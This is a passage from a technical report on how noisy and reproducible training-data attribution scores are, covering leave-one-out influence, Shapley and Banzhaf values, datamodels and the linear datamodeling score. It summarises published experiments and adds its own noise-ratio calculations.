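In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets that differed only in their starting weights, and hundreds more that differed only in which single training example was left out. The table gives the share of test cases on which at least two networks in a randomly chosen group disagreed.

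| Dataset | New starting weights | One example removed |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 26.2% |
| Adult (income) | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| Fashion images | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Colon tissue images | 3.7% | 4.2% |

On six of the datasets, removing one example caused disagreement on between a third and three-quarters as many test cases as new starting weights did. On the colon images, the number was slightly higher than with new weights. One randomly chosen example is unlikely to carry information relevant to 3% or more of test cases in most of these datasets, so most of the changes probably come from a small disturbance growing during training. In that respect, removing an example can act like drawing a new seed. The lower figures in most rows suggest that the networks kept something in common, so pairing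 would have helped here. However, $r$ can't be calculated from a count of cases with any disagreement.

Averaging over many runs can still recover an example's average effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete, choosing seeds independently for the full dataset and for each leave-one-out dataset. The outputs varied so much from run to run that single measurements had almost no correlation with the predicted effects, but averaging over many seeds made the correlation strong. Pairing runs by seed is therefore unnecessary if there are enough runs, and it is no substitute for averaging when the paired runs still diverge. The *LoRIF* experiment used both pairing and averaging.

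### Where paired runs stay together

Differences between networks have less time to grow in short runs. In Jordan's short runs, networks that differed by one slightly altered weight disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of test images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds. By the same calculation as before, $r$ is between about 0.12 and 0.18, which would reduce the number of runs needed by at most a fifth.

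Fixing the seed removes more of the variation on easy tasks. On handwritten digits, where Summers and Dinneen's networks were over 99% accurate, pairs of networks with a one-bit difference disagreed on 0.30% of images and pairs with every source of randomness varying disagreed on 0.56%, so $r$ is roughly 0.46.

Low learning rates slow the growth, since the factor $1-\eta h$ is closer to 1 when $\eta$ is small. Training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually. Kwok and colleagues lengthened the warm-up from 2% to 20% of the run, which kept the learning rate lower in the sensitive early period, and their paired networks became more stable. Larger batches and wider, shallower networks also helped. But even a wide, shallow network with the long warm-up diverged when they disturbed it at the very start. A low learning rate also doesn't make different seeds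 agree. Of the many rates Jordan tried, a fairly high one, 0.5, gave the least variation between seeds and the best accuracy.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a new task, starts from weights that are already past the most sensitive period of training. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained image classifiers were far more stable than networks with random starting weights. Pretraining had a less predictable effect on language models. The version of BERT with the longest pretraining diverged most on two of the tasks they tested, and longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo, a more recent model.

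Jordan's fine-tuning experiments also show that starting from the same pretrained model does not ensure similar results. Across 1,000 runs on a task of recognizing paraphrases, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.24 for the larger one. The runs used different seeds, so these figures measure the noise that pairing would need to cancel, not how much of it pairing would remove.

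### Why the sources of variation do not add up

One could try to remove the noise that pairing leaves by measuring how much each source contributes and holding the largest ones constant. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) measured these contributions in models that generate images. Training these models involves random starting weights, a random data order, and fresh random noise that the loss function adds to the images at every step. The paper scored each model by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better, and the models averaged about 35.

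| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Noise in the loss | 0.336 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| All three | 0.438 |

If the three effects were independent and additive, their variances would add, and the combined standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.336^2+0.294^2+0.221^2}$, or about 0.50. This is 14% higher than the measured value of 0.438.

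Such an overlap arises when the effect of one source depends on another. For example, a data order may work well with one set of starting weights but not another. The variance from changing either one alone includes this joint effect, so adding the two variances counts it twice. Fixing one source while the others vary therefore removes less variance than varying that source alone produces.

An overshoot of 14% could be chance, because the combined standard deviation was estimated from 25 runs, which gives it a standard error of about the same size. Jordan's 64-epoch experiment is much stronger evidence. In that experiment, varying one source while fixing the other two produced about as much variance as varying all three, so the separate variances add up to about three times the actual total.

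Dufour and colleagues also retrained one model 24 times with all three sources fixed, so that only hardware rounding could vary. The final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of FID was just 0.047, compared with 0.438 across seeds. This corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.99, so pairing could work very well for this score. The small spread may be partly because FID summarizes 50,000 images at once, and individual images may have changed more. Removing training images, which the researchers did not do, could also have separated the runs further than rounding did.

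## Evidence from varying the rest of the training data

Even without training noise, an example would have no single marginal influence, because its effect depends on which other examples the model trains on. Suppose a training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a rare bird. The loss on a test photograph of the same bird is 0.40 when the model trains on both, 0.41 when it trains on only one, and 0.70 when it trains on neither. Each photograph has a LOO influence of only 0.01, although removing both raises the loss by 0.30. If the training set contained only one of the photographs, its LOO influence would be 0.29.

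Wang and Jia (2022) note in *Data Banzhaf* that adding similar examples to a dataset lowers the value of those already in it. An alternative to LOO influence averages an example's marginal influence over many sets of other examples. These averages are usually more reproducible than LOO scores, but they mostly describe the example's effect in smaller training sets.

### Noise and the size of the training set

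Kwon and Zou analyze such averages one size at a time. Let $U(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on the set $S$, for instance its accuracy, so that a positive change means the example helped. In a dataset of $n$ examples, the average marginal contribution of example $i$ at size $j$ is

$$\Delta_j(i) = \underset{|S|=j-1}{\text{average}}\,\big[\,U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\,\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of $j-1$ other examples in the dataset. At $j=n$ there is only one such set, the whole of the remaining data, so $\Delta_n$ is the LOO influence.

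Kwon and Zou treat the other examples as a random draw from a population and calculate how much $\Delta_j$ would vary from one draw to the next. For large $n$, their theorem gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_j) \approx \frac{j^2\,\zeta_1}{n}$$

Here $\zeta_1$ measures how much the contribution of example $i$ depends on one other example. If we fix one member of $S$ and average the contribution over the possible choices of the rest, $\zeta_1$ is the variance of that average as the fixed member changes.

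The theorem requires that $j$ grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows, and that the ratio $\zeta_j/(j\zeta_1)$ stay bounded, where $\zeta_j$ is the variance of the contribution across random sets. Roughly, the second condition means that the separate effects of the other examples must account for a lasting share of that variance, so that it doesn't come almost entirely from particular combinations of them. Kwon and Zou could not prove that the ratio stays bounded, but it fell as $j$ rose in their simulations of linear and logistic regression.

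Under these conditions the variance is of the same order as $j\zeta_j/n$. This is because averaging over sets reduces noise only to the extent that the sets differ, and $n$ examples make only about $n/j$ sets of size $j$ with no members in common. For example, a dataset of 500 can be split into 50 separate sets of 10, but only two of 250. When $j=n$ there is only one set, so averaging can't reduce the noise.

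Since the signal usually shrinks in larger training sets, Kwon and Zou expect the signal-to-noise ratio to fall as $j$ rises, but they don't prove it. The factor $j^2$ makes it look as if the noise must grow. However, $\zeta_1$ depends on $j$ too, and it normally gets smaller, since any one of the other examples also matters less in a larger set. The power laws that Covert and colleagues fitted give an idea of how this balances out. If the average contribution falls as $1/j^{\alpha}$ and $\zeta_j$ falls as $1/j^{\beta}$, then

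$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \propto \sqrt{n}\; j^{\,\beta/2-\alpha-1/2}$$

For small neural networks, the exponent is −1 in the middle of the ranges they found, so doubling $j$ halves the ratio. For logistic regression with $\alpha=1.25$, the ratio would rise with $j$ if $\beta$ were above 3.5, and their range for $\beta$ includes such values.

The theorem is far from covering LOO influence. When $n$ is 500, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 22, but LOO corresponds to $j=500$. Kwon and Zou therefore rely on simulations to argue that LOO is especially noisy. They generated datasets of 500 examples from a linear regression with ten inputs and from a logistic regression with three, and measured performance on 500 further examples. In both settings, the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as $j$ increased.

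They also tested whether the contributions distinguish mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones. In four datasets of 200 examples each, they flipped the labels of a random 10% and trained logistic regressions on subsets of every size. In small subsets, the mislabeled examples contributed clearly less than the others. The gap shrank as the subsets grew, and above about $j=150$ the 95% confidence bands of the two groups overlapped in all four datasets.

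This is the motivation for Beta Shapley, which is a weighted average of the contributions at all sizes:

$$\psi(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\Delta_j(i)$$

The weights $w_j$ average 1, and the two parameters of a Beta distribution set their shape. Equal weights give the Data Shapley value, an earlier measure from game theory. The Beta(16,1) version puts most of the weight on small sets, while LOO puts all of it on $j=n$.

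Kwon and Zou used the scores to look for flipped labels in 15 datasets. They graded each method by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that the method flags. Beta(16,1) averaged 0.458, Data Shapley 0.411 and LOO 0.178. Since 10% of the labels were wrong, flagging every example would score 0.18, so LOO did no better than that. Using only $j=2$, the opposite extreme from LOO, gave 0.442, slightly below Beta(16,1), which Kwon and Zou explain by noting that training often fails with so few examples.

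Favoring small sets does not always work best. When Kwon and Zou deleted the lowest-valued examples from the full dataset and retrained, Data Shapley did slightly better than the versions that favor small sets. They attributed this to Data Shapley weighting all set sizes equally, which captures more of the effect examples have in large sets. Similarly, the CIFAR-10 images that Covert and colleagues chose for a small training set were of little use in a larger one.

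### One pool of runs for every example

Calculating $\Delta_j$ directly takes separate training runs for each example. Feldman and Zhang's method in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* avoids this by using the same pool of runs for every example. A toy case with four examples and four runs shows how this works.

| Run | Training subset | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0.40 |
| 2 | A, C | 0.50 |
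| 3 | B, D | 0.60 |
| 4 | C, D | 0.70 |

The runs without A have an average loss of 0.65 and the runs with A have 0.45, so A scores +0.20. Regrouping the same four runs gives +0.10 for B, −0.10 for C and −0.20 for D. With so few runs, the scores are unreliable. Every run contains exactly one of A and D, so A may look helpful only because D is harmful. Training on thousands of random subsets largely removes such coincidences.

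Feldman and Zhang tested how well these scores repeat on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They did the whole procedure twice, each time with 2,000 runs, new subsets and new training randomness. From each set of runs they selected pairs of training and test images where the training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. The first set gave 1,095 pairs and the second 1,062, and about 82% of the pairs in each also appeared in the other.

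This is good agreement given that both the seeds and the subsets changed, but it applies only to exceptionally large effects. Feldman and Zhang chose the threshold of 0.15 partly because the two selections agreed well there, and clearly less well at around 0.1. All the subsets also came from the same 50,000 images, so the experiment does not show whether the scores would hold up in a newly collected dataset.

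The selected effects were also checked in the full training set. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% over 100 runs with all the data to 45.4% over 100 runs without the training images in the selected pairs. This confirms that those training images matter as a group, but not that each individual score is right.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a regression to the pool of runs instead of comparing averages. For one test image, they predict the output of a model trained on the subset $S$ as

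$$\hat f(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

Each weight $\theta_i$ estimates the effect of including training image $i$. The output is the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A comparison of averages treats the effects of all the other images as noise, while a regression can explain part of that variation. But the regression has to estimate 50,000 weights for every test image, so Ilyas and colleagues add a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. A regression fitted to 300,000 runs without the penalty predicted new outputs less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 runs with it.

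Each of those 300,000 runs trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and the same runs were used for every test image. A run took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could complete all the runs in about a week. That many runs is feasible for a model trained on small photographs, but not for a large language model.

For new random halves of the training set, the fitted formulas' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual outputs averaged over 100 runs per subset. This figure pools many test images, so some of the agreement comes from certain images being easy whatever the subset, but the relationship also held for the individual images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted. They then removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, choosing the groups in several ways for each test image. The predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation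 of 0.98.

A simple sum can work even when examples depend on one another, as the two bird photographs do. In random halves of the data, each photograph appears without the other about half the time, so its weight is the average of 0.01 and 0.29, or 0.15. The sum therefore predicts a change of 0.30 when both are removed from the full set, which is exactly the true change, but it predicts 0.15 when only one is removed and the true change is 0.01. Good predictions for groups can thus coexist with large errors for single examples, and the smallest groups in the removal test had ten images.

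### The choice of subset size

The bird example also shows why subset size matters. If each subset contains a fraction $q$ of the data, the second photograph is missing from a fraction $1-q$ of the subsets, and the average influence of the first photograph is $0.01q + 0.29(1-q)$. This average is 0.26 when the subsets hold 10% of the data and 0.09 when they hold 70%. It approaches the LOO influence of 0.01 only as $q$ approaches 1.

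Feldman and Zhang describe the choice of $q$ as a compromise. Larger subsets bring the scores closer to LOO influence but leave fewer runs that lack any given example. For a given amount of noise in the outputs, the variance of a score is proportional to $1/[q(1-q)]$. Going from 70% to 99% of the data would therefore require 21 times as many runs for the same precision, and the effects would usually be smaller.

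The differences grow with the number of near-duplicates. Suppose six training images are almost the same and the model needs only one of them. Each image then matters only in subsets that contain none of the other five, which is about 3% of random subsets holding half the training data but 59% of those holding a tenth. Ilyas and colleagues show a real case, a test image for which the regression on 10% subsets gave its largest weights to a set of near-duplicates that the regression on 50% subsets missed. For other test images the reverse happened. They hypothesize that small subsets bring out relationships that depend on larger groups of training images.

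They found no single best fraction of the training data to include in each subset. Subsets of 50% worked well for predicting the effects of removing images from CIFAR-10, and they used 75% for a collection of satellite images. Each fraction worked better for some kinds of removal than for others.

Estimators that avoid retraining for each example can also average over subsets. *TRAK* (2023) introduces one that calculates scores from the gradients of trained models and averages them over models trained on different random subsets, because scores from a single model are specific to that model's training set. Scores from models trained on random halves of the data also predicted outputs well at other subset sizes, though with somewhat lower correlations.

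### Rankings that withstand noise

Wang and Jia give a theoretical argument for using random halves. Their preferred score, the Banzhaf value, is an example's average marginal contribution over all possible sets of the other examples, with every set counting equally. In a large dataset nearly all of these sets contain about half of the examples, so the Banzhaf value is close to the average effect in a random half. (Feldman and Zhang identify this average with the Shapley value, but the Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of set, not to every set.)

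Wang and Jia compare scores by how much error in the performance values $U(S)$ their rankings can withstand. They consider pairs of examples in which one contributes more than the other on average at every set size, by at least $\tau$. A score's safety margin is the smallest total error that could reverse its ranking of such a pair, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in $U(S)$ over every possible training set $S$.

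For a dataset of ten examples, the safety margin of Data Shapley is 5.8 times that of LOO, and the margin of the Banzhaf value is 16 times as large as LOO's. With $n$ examples, the Banzhaf margin is $2^{n/2-1}$ times the LOO margin. Wang and Jia prove that no score in the same family, which includes every weighted average of the contributions $\Delta_j$, has a larger margin. Comparing two examples by LOO uses only two entries in the list, the performance without each of them, so modest errors in those two can reverse the result. The Banzhaf comparison spreads its weight evenly, so errors must affect a great many entries to reverse it.

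The exponential factor overstates the practical advantage. If every entry has a random error of typical size $\sigma$, the total error is about $\sigma 2^{n/2}$, which grows as fast as the margin. Nobody trains a model on every subset, and with a few thousand runs, the noise in a Banzhaf score falls with the square root of the number of runs, as it does for any average. The guarantee also applies only to pairs of examples that keep the same order at every set size, and Covert and colleagues found that the order often changes. Wang and Jia acknowledge as a limitation that they consider the worst possible errors, which real training noise may not resemble.

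To estimate Banzhaf values, they include each example in a run with probability one half, then compare the average result of the runs with it to the average result of the runs without it. They prove that the Banzhaf value is the only score in the family that this comparison can estimate.

In an experiment on neural networks, Wang and Jia scored CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the training seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.001 for LOO, 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Part of the Banzhaf value's advantage over LOO must come from averaging, since a LOO score uses one run with the example and one without it, while a Banzhaf score can use every run in the pool.

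A repeatable ranking is not necessarily useful. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and looked for the mislabeled examples among those with the lowest scores. The Banzhaf value outperformed LOO on 12 datasets but was the best of all the methods on only six. On a fraud dataset, its F1 score was 0.47, compared with 0.65 for Data Shapley.

*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports worse results for the Banzhaf value. It compared eleven methods on training sets of 1,000 examples, with 50 repetitions. The Banzhaf value, LOO and influence functions all found flipped labels about as well as random scores did, while Data Shapley and Beta Shapley did clearly better. The experiment may have put the Banzhaf value at a disadvantage in two ways. The models were logistic regressions, which have little or no training noise for it to withstand. Jiang and colleagues also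 limited the Banzhaf estimates to 1,000 training runs, whereas they used settings similar to those in the original papers for Data Shapley and Beta Shapley.

### Trajectory-based scores on new training data

There is very little direct evidence on how trajectory-based scores vary across training splits. Researchers usually test whether these scores repeat by changing the seed and keeping the data the same. For example, *f-INE* reports how much its scores vary across three training seeds, and does the same for LESS, a method based on gradients from saved checkpoints. A direct test of splits would train a model on each of two random samples that share some examples, then compare the scores of the shared examples.

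A trajectory-based score for either bird photograph should depend on whether the other is in the training set. Once a model has learned from one, it fits the other better, so the second has a smaller gradient and changes the weights less. The score may depend on the other photograph less than LOO influence does, because both photographs can be scored for the updates they produced even though the model didn't need either one alone.

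Ilyas and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image on average. Using their regression weights, they found such groups with fewer than 40 images for a fifth of the test images. They also searched using influence functions, the trajectory-based method TracIn, and similarity in a pretrained network's internal representation. Even with the best of these, they had to remove more than 600 images to get the same result. TracIn was therefore a much poorer guide to average effects over many runs than weights fitted to such runs, but scores can be inaccurate in this sense and still vary little between runs.

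### New evaluation data

Testing the effect of a new evaluation split takes much less compute because it requires no new training runs. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports such a test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 200 training pairs, each containing a prompt and either a refusal or a helpful answer.

The researchers fitted a linear regression that uses 75 features of the model's internal activity to predict how strongly it tends to refuse each evaluation prompt. For each training pair, they took one gradient step on that pair alone, starting from the same unmodified model, and calculated how the step would change the regression's weights. A pair gets a positive score if the weights move further in the direction they already point. This influence method is neither LOO nor trajectory-based. Every step started from the same model, so the researchers had no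 recorded training run to follow and never varied the other training data.

Two of the evaluation splits contained only harmful prompts. One had 5,326, and the other had 3,986, chosen so that the model refused half of those. The two splits' rankings of the 200 training pairs had a correlation of 0.862 and shared 40 of their top 50 pairs. However, both splits came from the same pool of 5,500 harmful prompts and had at least 3,812 in common, so they were far from independent. The correlation mainly shows that the balance between refused and answered prompts made little difference.

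A third split of 5,000 prompts was half harmful and half harmless. Its rankings correlated with those from the other two splits at 0.627 to 0.721. The correlations dropped both because the third split contained different prompts and because it tested a different behavior. On harmful prompts alone, the regression describes which harmful requests the model refuses, while on the mixed set it also has to describe how the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

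The researchers' three samples of 2,000 harmful prompts are a better test of chance variation because the behavior stays the same. The regression was much less stable at this size, and any two samples shared only two to four of their five most heavily weighted features. The researchers found that influence rankings also became substantially less stable, and they recommend larger evaluation sets.

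## Experiments that average over many retrainings

With enough training runs, the effect of removing one example becomes measurable, at least in small models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out influence is noisy but not broken. So influence functions may have failed earlier tests partly because the retrained models were too noisy.

### Influence as a difference between distributions

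Let $X$ be a model's output on some test example when the training set includes the example of interest, and $Y$ the output when it doesn't. Both vary with the seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional influence as any measure of the difference between the distributions of $X$ and $Y$, and they use three such measures:

$$\text{mean: } \mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y] \qquad \text{variance: } \mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X) \qquad \text{Wasserstein: } W_2(X,Y)$$

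Mean influence is the same as expected influence, apart from the order of subtraction. Variance influence is positive if removing the example makes the output less predictable from run to run. The Wasserstein distance responds to both kinds of change. To estimate it from two equally large sets of runs, sort the outputs in each set, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on upward, and take the root mean square of the differences within pairs. For two normal distributions with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$, it has a simple form:

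$$W_2^2 = (\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2 + (s_X-s_Y)^2$$

Suppose removing an example moves the mean output by only 0.01 but raises the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.15. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.051, about five times the change in the mean. However, even two sets of runs on identical data differ by chance, so the estimated Wasserstein distance between them is above zero, which makes a tiny effect hard to distinguish from no effect.

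The choice of measure changes which data look influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues drew 20 random training subsets, each lacking a tenth of the data, and ranked them by how much training on each one changed the outputs of two networks, one that predicts concrete strength and one that recognizes handwritten digits. The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance shared 47% of their top two subsets for concrete and 54% for digits. The rankings by mean and by variance shared only 8% and 11%, about the 10% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each estimate used 50 seeds and a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%.

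Changes in variance were also hard to predict. Among the methods that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested on these subsets, only unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every update of a run, predicted these changes well. Influence functions did better in a separate demonstration on handwritten digits, where retraining confirmed that removing the examples they identified reduced the variance of an output.

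### Leave-one-out retraining with hundreds of seeds

The main evidence that LOO influence contains a usable signal comes from an experiment on the concrete dataset. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on the full dataset, using many seeds and 580 updates per run. For each run, they used unrolled differentiation to predict how the output on one fixed test input would shift if a given training example were missing. They added these shifts to the actual outputs to predict the distribution of outputs without that example. They then retrained without it, using new seeds, and compared the resulting distribution with the predicted one.

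Single runs showed almost no correlation because the distribution was wide and nearly the same whichever example was removed. The means did differ slightly, though, and the correlation between the predicted and actual means approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. This is good evidence that the signal exists, but it doesn't show much about how accurate such predictions usually are, because it concerns one test input in one small network and the paper does not state how many examples the researchers removed.

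The experiment also did not test influence functions. In a conference poster, Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the poor LOO results of influence functions to earlier work using too few samples. Their evidence is indirect. On the concrete data, the predictions of influence functions and unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, as expected from a theorem in the paper. But even if this correlation and the 0.9 correlation between unrolled differentiation and retraining applied to the same examples, they would only guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62 between influence functions and retraining.

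### How much of the earlier failure was noise

The poor results that Mlodozeniec and colleagues want to explain come largely from *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). In that paper, Basu, Pope and Feizi tested influence functions on image classifiers ranging from small networks to the 50-layer ResNet-50. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended on the choice of test example, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the random approximation used in place of the inverse Hessian.

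Noise could explain some of this. It is a less convincing explanation for the effect of the Hessian approximation, which changes the estimates but not the retrained models. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also returned to these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They started with models that satisfy the convexity assumptions and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence functions.

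The five-part breakdown by Bae and colleagues suggests that averaging would close only part of the gap between the influence estimate and the leave-one-out (LOO) effect. One large part of the gap came from retraining with new random starting weights, and averaging over seeds would remove any random component of that part. Damping and early stopping would still make the estimate differ from the average LOO effect.

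Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a remaining gap. They derive the influence function as an approximation to LOO influence by assuming that all checkpoints in a run, and their Hessians, are identical. In a real run, the weights and curvature change a great deal, and the learning rate usually changes too. If those changes matter, influence functions will be wrong about the average effect, and retraining more models won't fix that.

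Even precise LOO scores may not be useful. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a test on CIFAR-10 training data that included 20 poisoned images, planted to corrupt the model. Influence functions placed only two of them among the 190 highest-scoring training images. The researchers then trained 39 models, each without one image, and found that many of the poisoned images had LOO effects nearly as low as those of clean images. They concluded that a more precise LOO estimate would not detect the poison either.

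Retraining one model per image is not enough to establish this, because training noise could hide a real difference. The conclusion is still plausible because the poisoned images may be redundant. As with the two bird photographs, removing one poisoned image may have little effect while the other 19 remain, no matter how many runs are averaged.

### Leave-one-out influence in a language model

The GPT-2 experiment in *LoRIF* tested influence functions against averaged LOO retraining. It used 2,550 runs, with 50 paired seeds, to measure the effect of removing each of 50 sequences from a set of 1,024. The researchers chose the 50 sequences at random before calculating any scores, so they did not limit the test to examples with unusually large estimated effects.

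For each of 487 test passages, they averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds. They also averaged the influence scores calculated from each of the 50 full-data models. Then they computed the Spearman rank correlation between the averaged scores and the measured effects of the 50 removals. The table gives the average correlation over passages for two influence-function methods that save memory by compressing the gradients.

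| Method | Mean rank correlation with LOO effects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385–0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353–0.377 |

Both methods provide real information about the effects of single sequences, but their rankings are far from accurate. The conditions favored a clear result because the training set was small, so each sequence mattered more, and each run had only 384 updates at a low learning rate, so paired runs had little time to diverge.

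The intervals understate how much the correlations would vary in a new experiment, because they leave out retraining noise and hold the 50 removed sequences fixed. A rank correlation over 50 items has a standard error of roughly 0.14 when the correlation is weak. All 487 passages use the same 50 removals, so averaging over passages may not reduce that error as much as the intervals imply. The difference between the methods is more trustworthy than either correlation alone, because both methods were tested on the same removals with the same noise.

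It is also unclear how much of the gap between 0.4 and a perfect correlation is due to the estimators. Some of it must come from noise left in the measured effects after averaging over 50 seeds. Comparing the effects measured with 25 of the seeds to those measured with the other 25 would show how much, but the paper does not report this.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually avoid the weak signal of single removals by testing their estimates on much larger changes to the training data. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* introduced. It involves the following steps:

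1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of the examples.
2. For one test example, predict the output of a model trained on each subset $S$ by adding up the influence scores of the examples in $S$. Call this prediction $G(S)$.
3. Train $R$ models with different seeds on each subset and average their outputs on the test example.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and averaged outputs across the $M$ subsets.
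5. Repeat the comparison for other test examples, using the same trained models, and average the correlations.

A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly. The noise limit on a perfect method, $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, also scales down the scores of imperfect ones. To show this, Vary and colleagues write $\lambda$ as $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$, the variance due to the seed divided by the variance of the expected output $F(S)$ across subsets. Training noise adds $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ to the variance of the averaged outputs but, being independent of the predictions, leaves their covariance with the predictions unchanged:

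$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,F)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(G)\,(\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R)}} = \frac{\text{noise-free correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from many trained models. For CIFAR-10, they trained on 300 random halves of the data with 40 seeds each, for a total of 12,000 runs. They used 400 subsets and 20 seeds for both QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The table shows the factor by which noise multiplies the correlation.

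| Dataset and model | $\lambda$ | 1 seed per subset | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.475 | 0.770 | 0.924 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.917 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.848 | 0.963 | 0.990 |

On CIFAR-10, a method with a noise-free correlation of 0.5 would therefore score about 0.24 with one seed per subset and 0.39 with five. A method tested with five seeds would look much better than an equally good method tested with one seed.

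The two language models may have lower ratios partly because they started from pretrained weights, while the image classifier started from random ones. The ratio for WikiText-2 also excludes some of the noise. Every subset in that experiment used the same set of seeds, and Vary and colleagues subtracted the effect that a seed had on all subsets alike, since that effect does not change how the subsets rank.

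Once $\lambda$ is known, multiplying the measured correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$ corrects it. The same formula can predict the score a test with more seeds would give, which helps when comparing results with published ones. Two seeds per subset were enough to reproduce the usual five-seed score, with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs for the same accuracy.

The formula applies to Pearson correlation, while the LDS uses rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert between the two by assuming that predictions and outputs jointly follow a normal distribution. The data did not fit this assumption perfectly, especially on WikiText-2, but in the 220 settings they checked, the average LDS was within 0.006 of the value the assumption implies.

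They also correct a bias that arises from having few subsets. With $M$ subsets, the sample rank correlation differs from the true value $\rho$ by $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$ on average, where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings. Kendall's tau is usually closer to zero than $\rho$, so the bias generally makes methods look worse. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score from 96.

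Influence scores are noisy too, because they depend on the trained model used to calculate them. Averaging the scores over several models reduces this noise, just as using more seeds reduces noise in the retrained outputs. Vary and colleagues could therefore predict the LDS of a large group of models from a small group. On CIFAR-10 and QNLI, scores from two models were usually enough to predict it to within 0.008, although the noisier single-model version of TRAK needed five models on CIFAR-10.

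Some methods still score low after correcting for noise. EK-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates the curvature one layer at a time, had an LDS of 0.464 on WikiText-2 with scores averaged over ten models and five retraining seeds per subset. Removing the remaining training noise would raise this only to about 0.48. The rest of the shortfall must come mainly from errors in the scores or from effects that are not additive across examples. *LoRIF* reports a similar LDS for EK-FAC, 0.394, on a much larger collection of Wikipedia text. The methods LoRIF and LoGRA scored 0.343 and 0.312 there, slightly below their correlations with LOO effects in the small experiment.

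### From random halves to single examples

The CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43 is for random halves of the training set (25,000 of 50,000 images), not single images. Two such halves typically share only 12,500 images. Vary and colleagues do not give a ratio for single images, so the estimate here is this report's own, based on their figures.

Suppose that each image $i$ adds a fixed amount $\theta_i$ to the output whenever the training set includes it, and that these amounts have variance $v$ across images. For random subsets with a fraction $\alpha$ of $n$ images, the variance of the expected output is then

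$$\sigma_F^2 \approx n\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,v$$

The average of the $\theta_i$ plays no role because all the subsets are the same size. Dividing the noise variance by $v$ instead of $\sigma_F^2$ gives the ratio for a single image:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{v} \approx \lambda\,n\,\alpha(1-\alpha) = 3.43 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.25 \approx 43{,}000$$

The square root of 43,000 is about 207, so the standard deviation of the output between seeds is about 200 times the typical difference between one image's effect and the average effect. If the average effect is close to zero, the sample-size formula implies that detecting an effect of this size at two standard errors takes about 343,000 runs in each arm.

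The same calculation gives the number of runs needed to test an estimator on single removals. The last column of the table shows how many models to train without each example for a perfect estimator to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the measured LOO effects.

| Dataset | Training examples | Ratio for random halves | Estimated ratio for one example | Runs per removed example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
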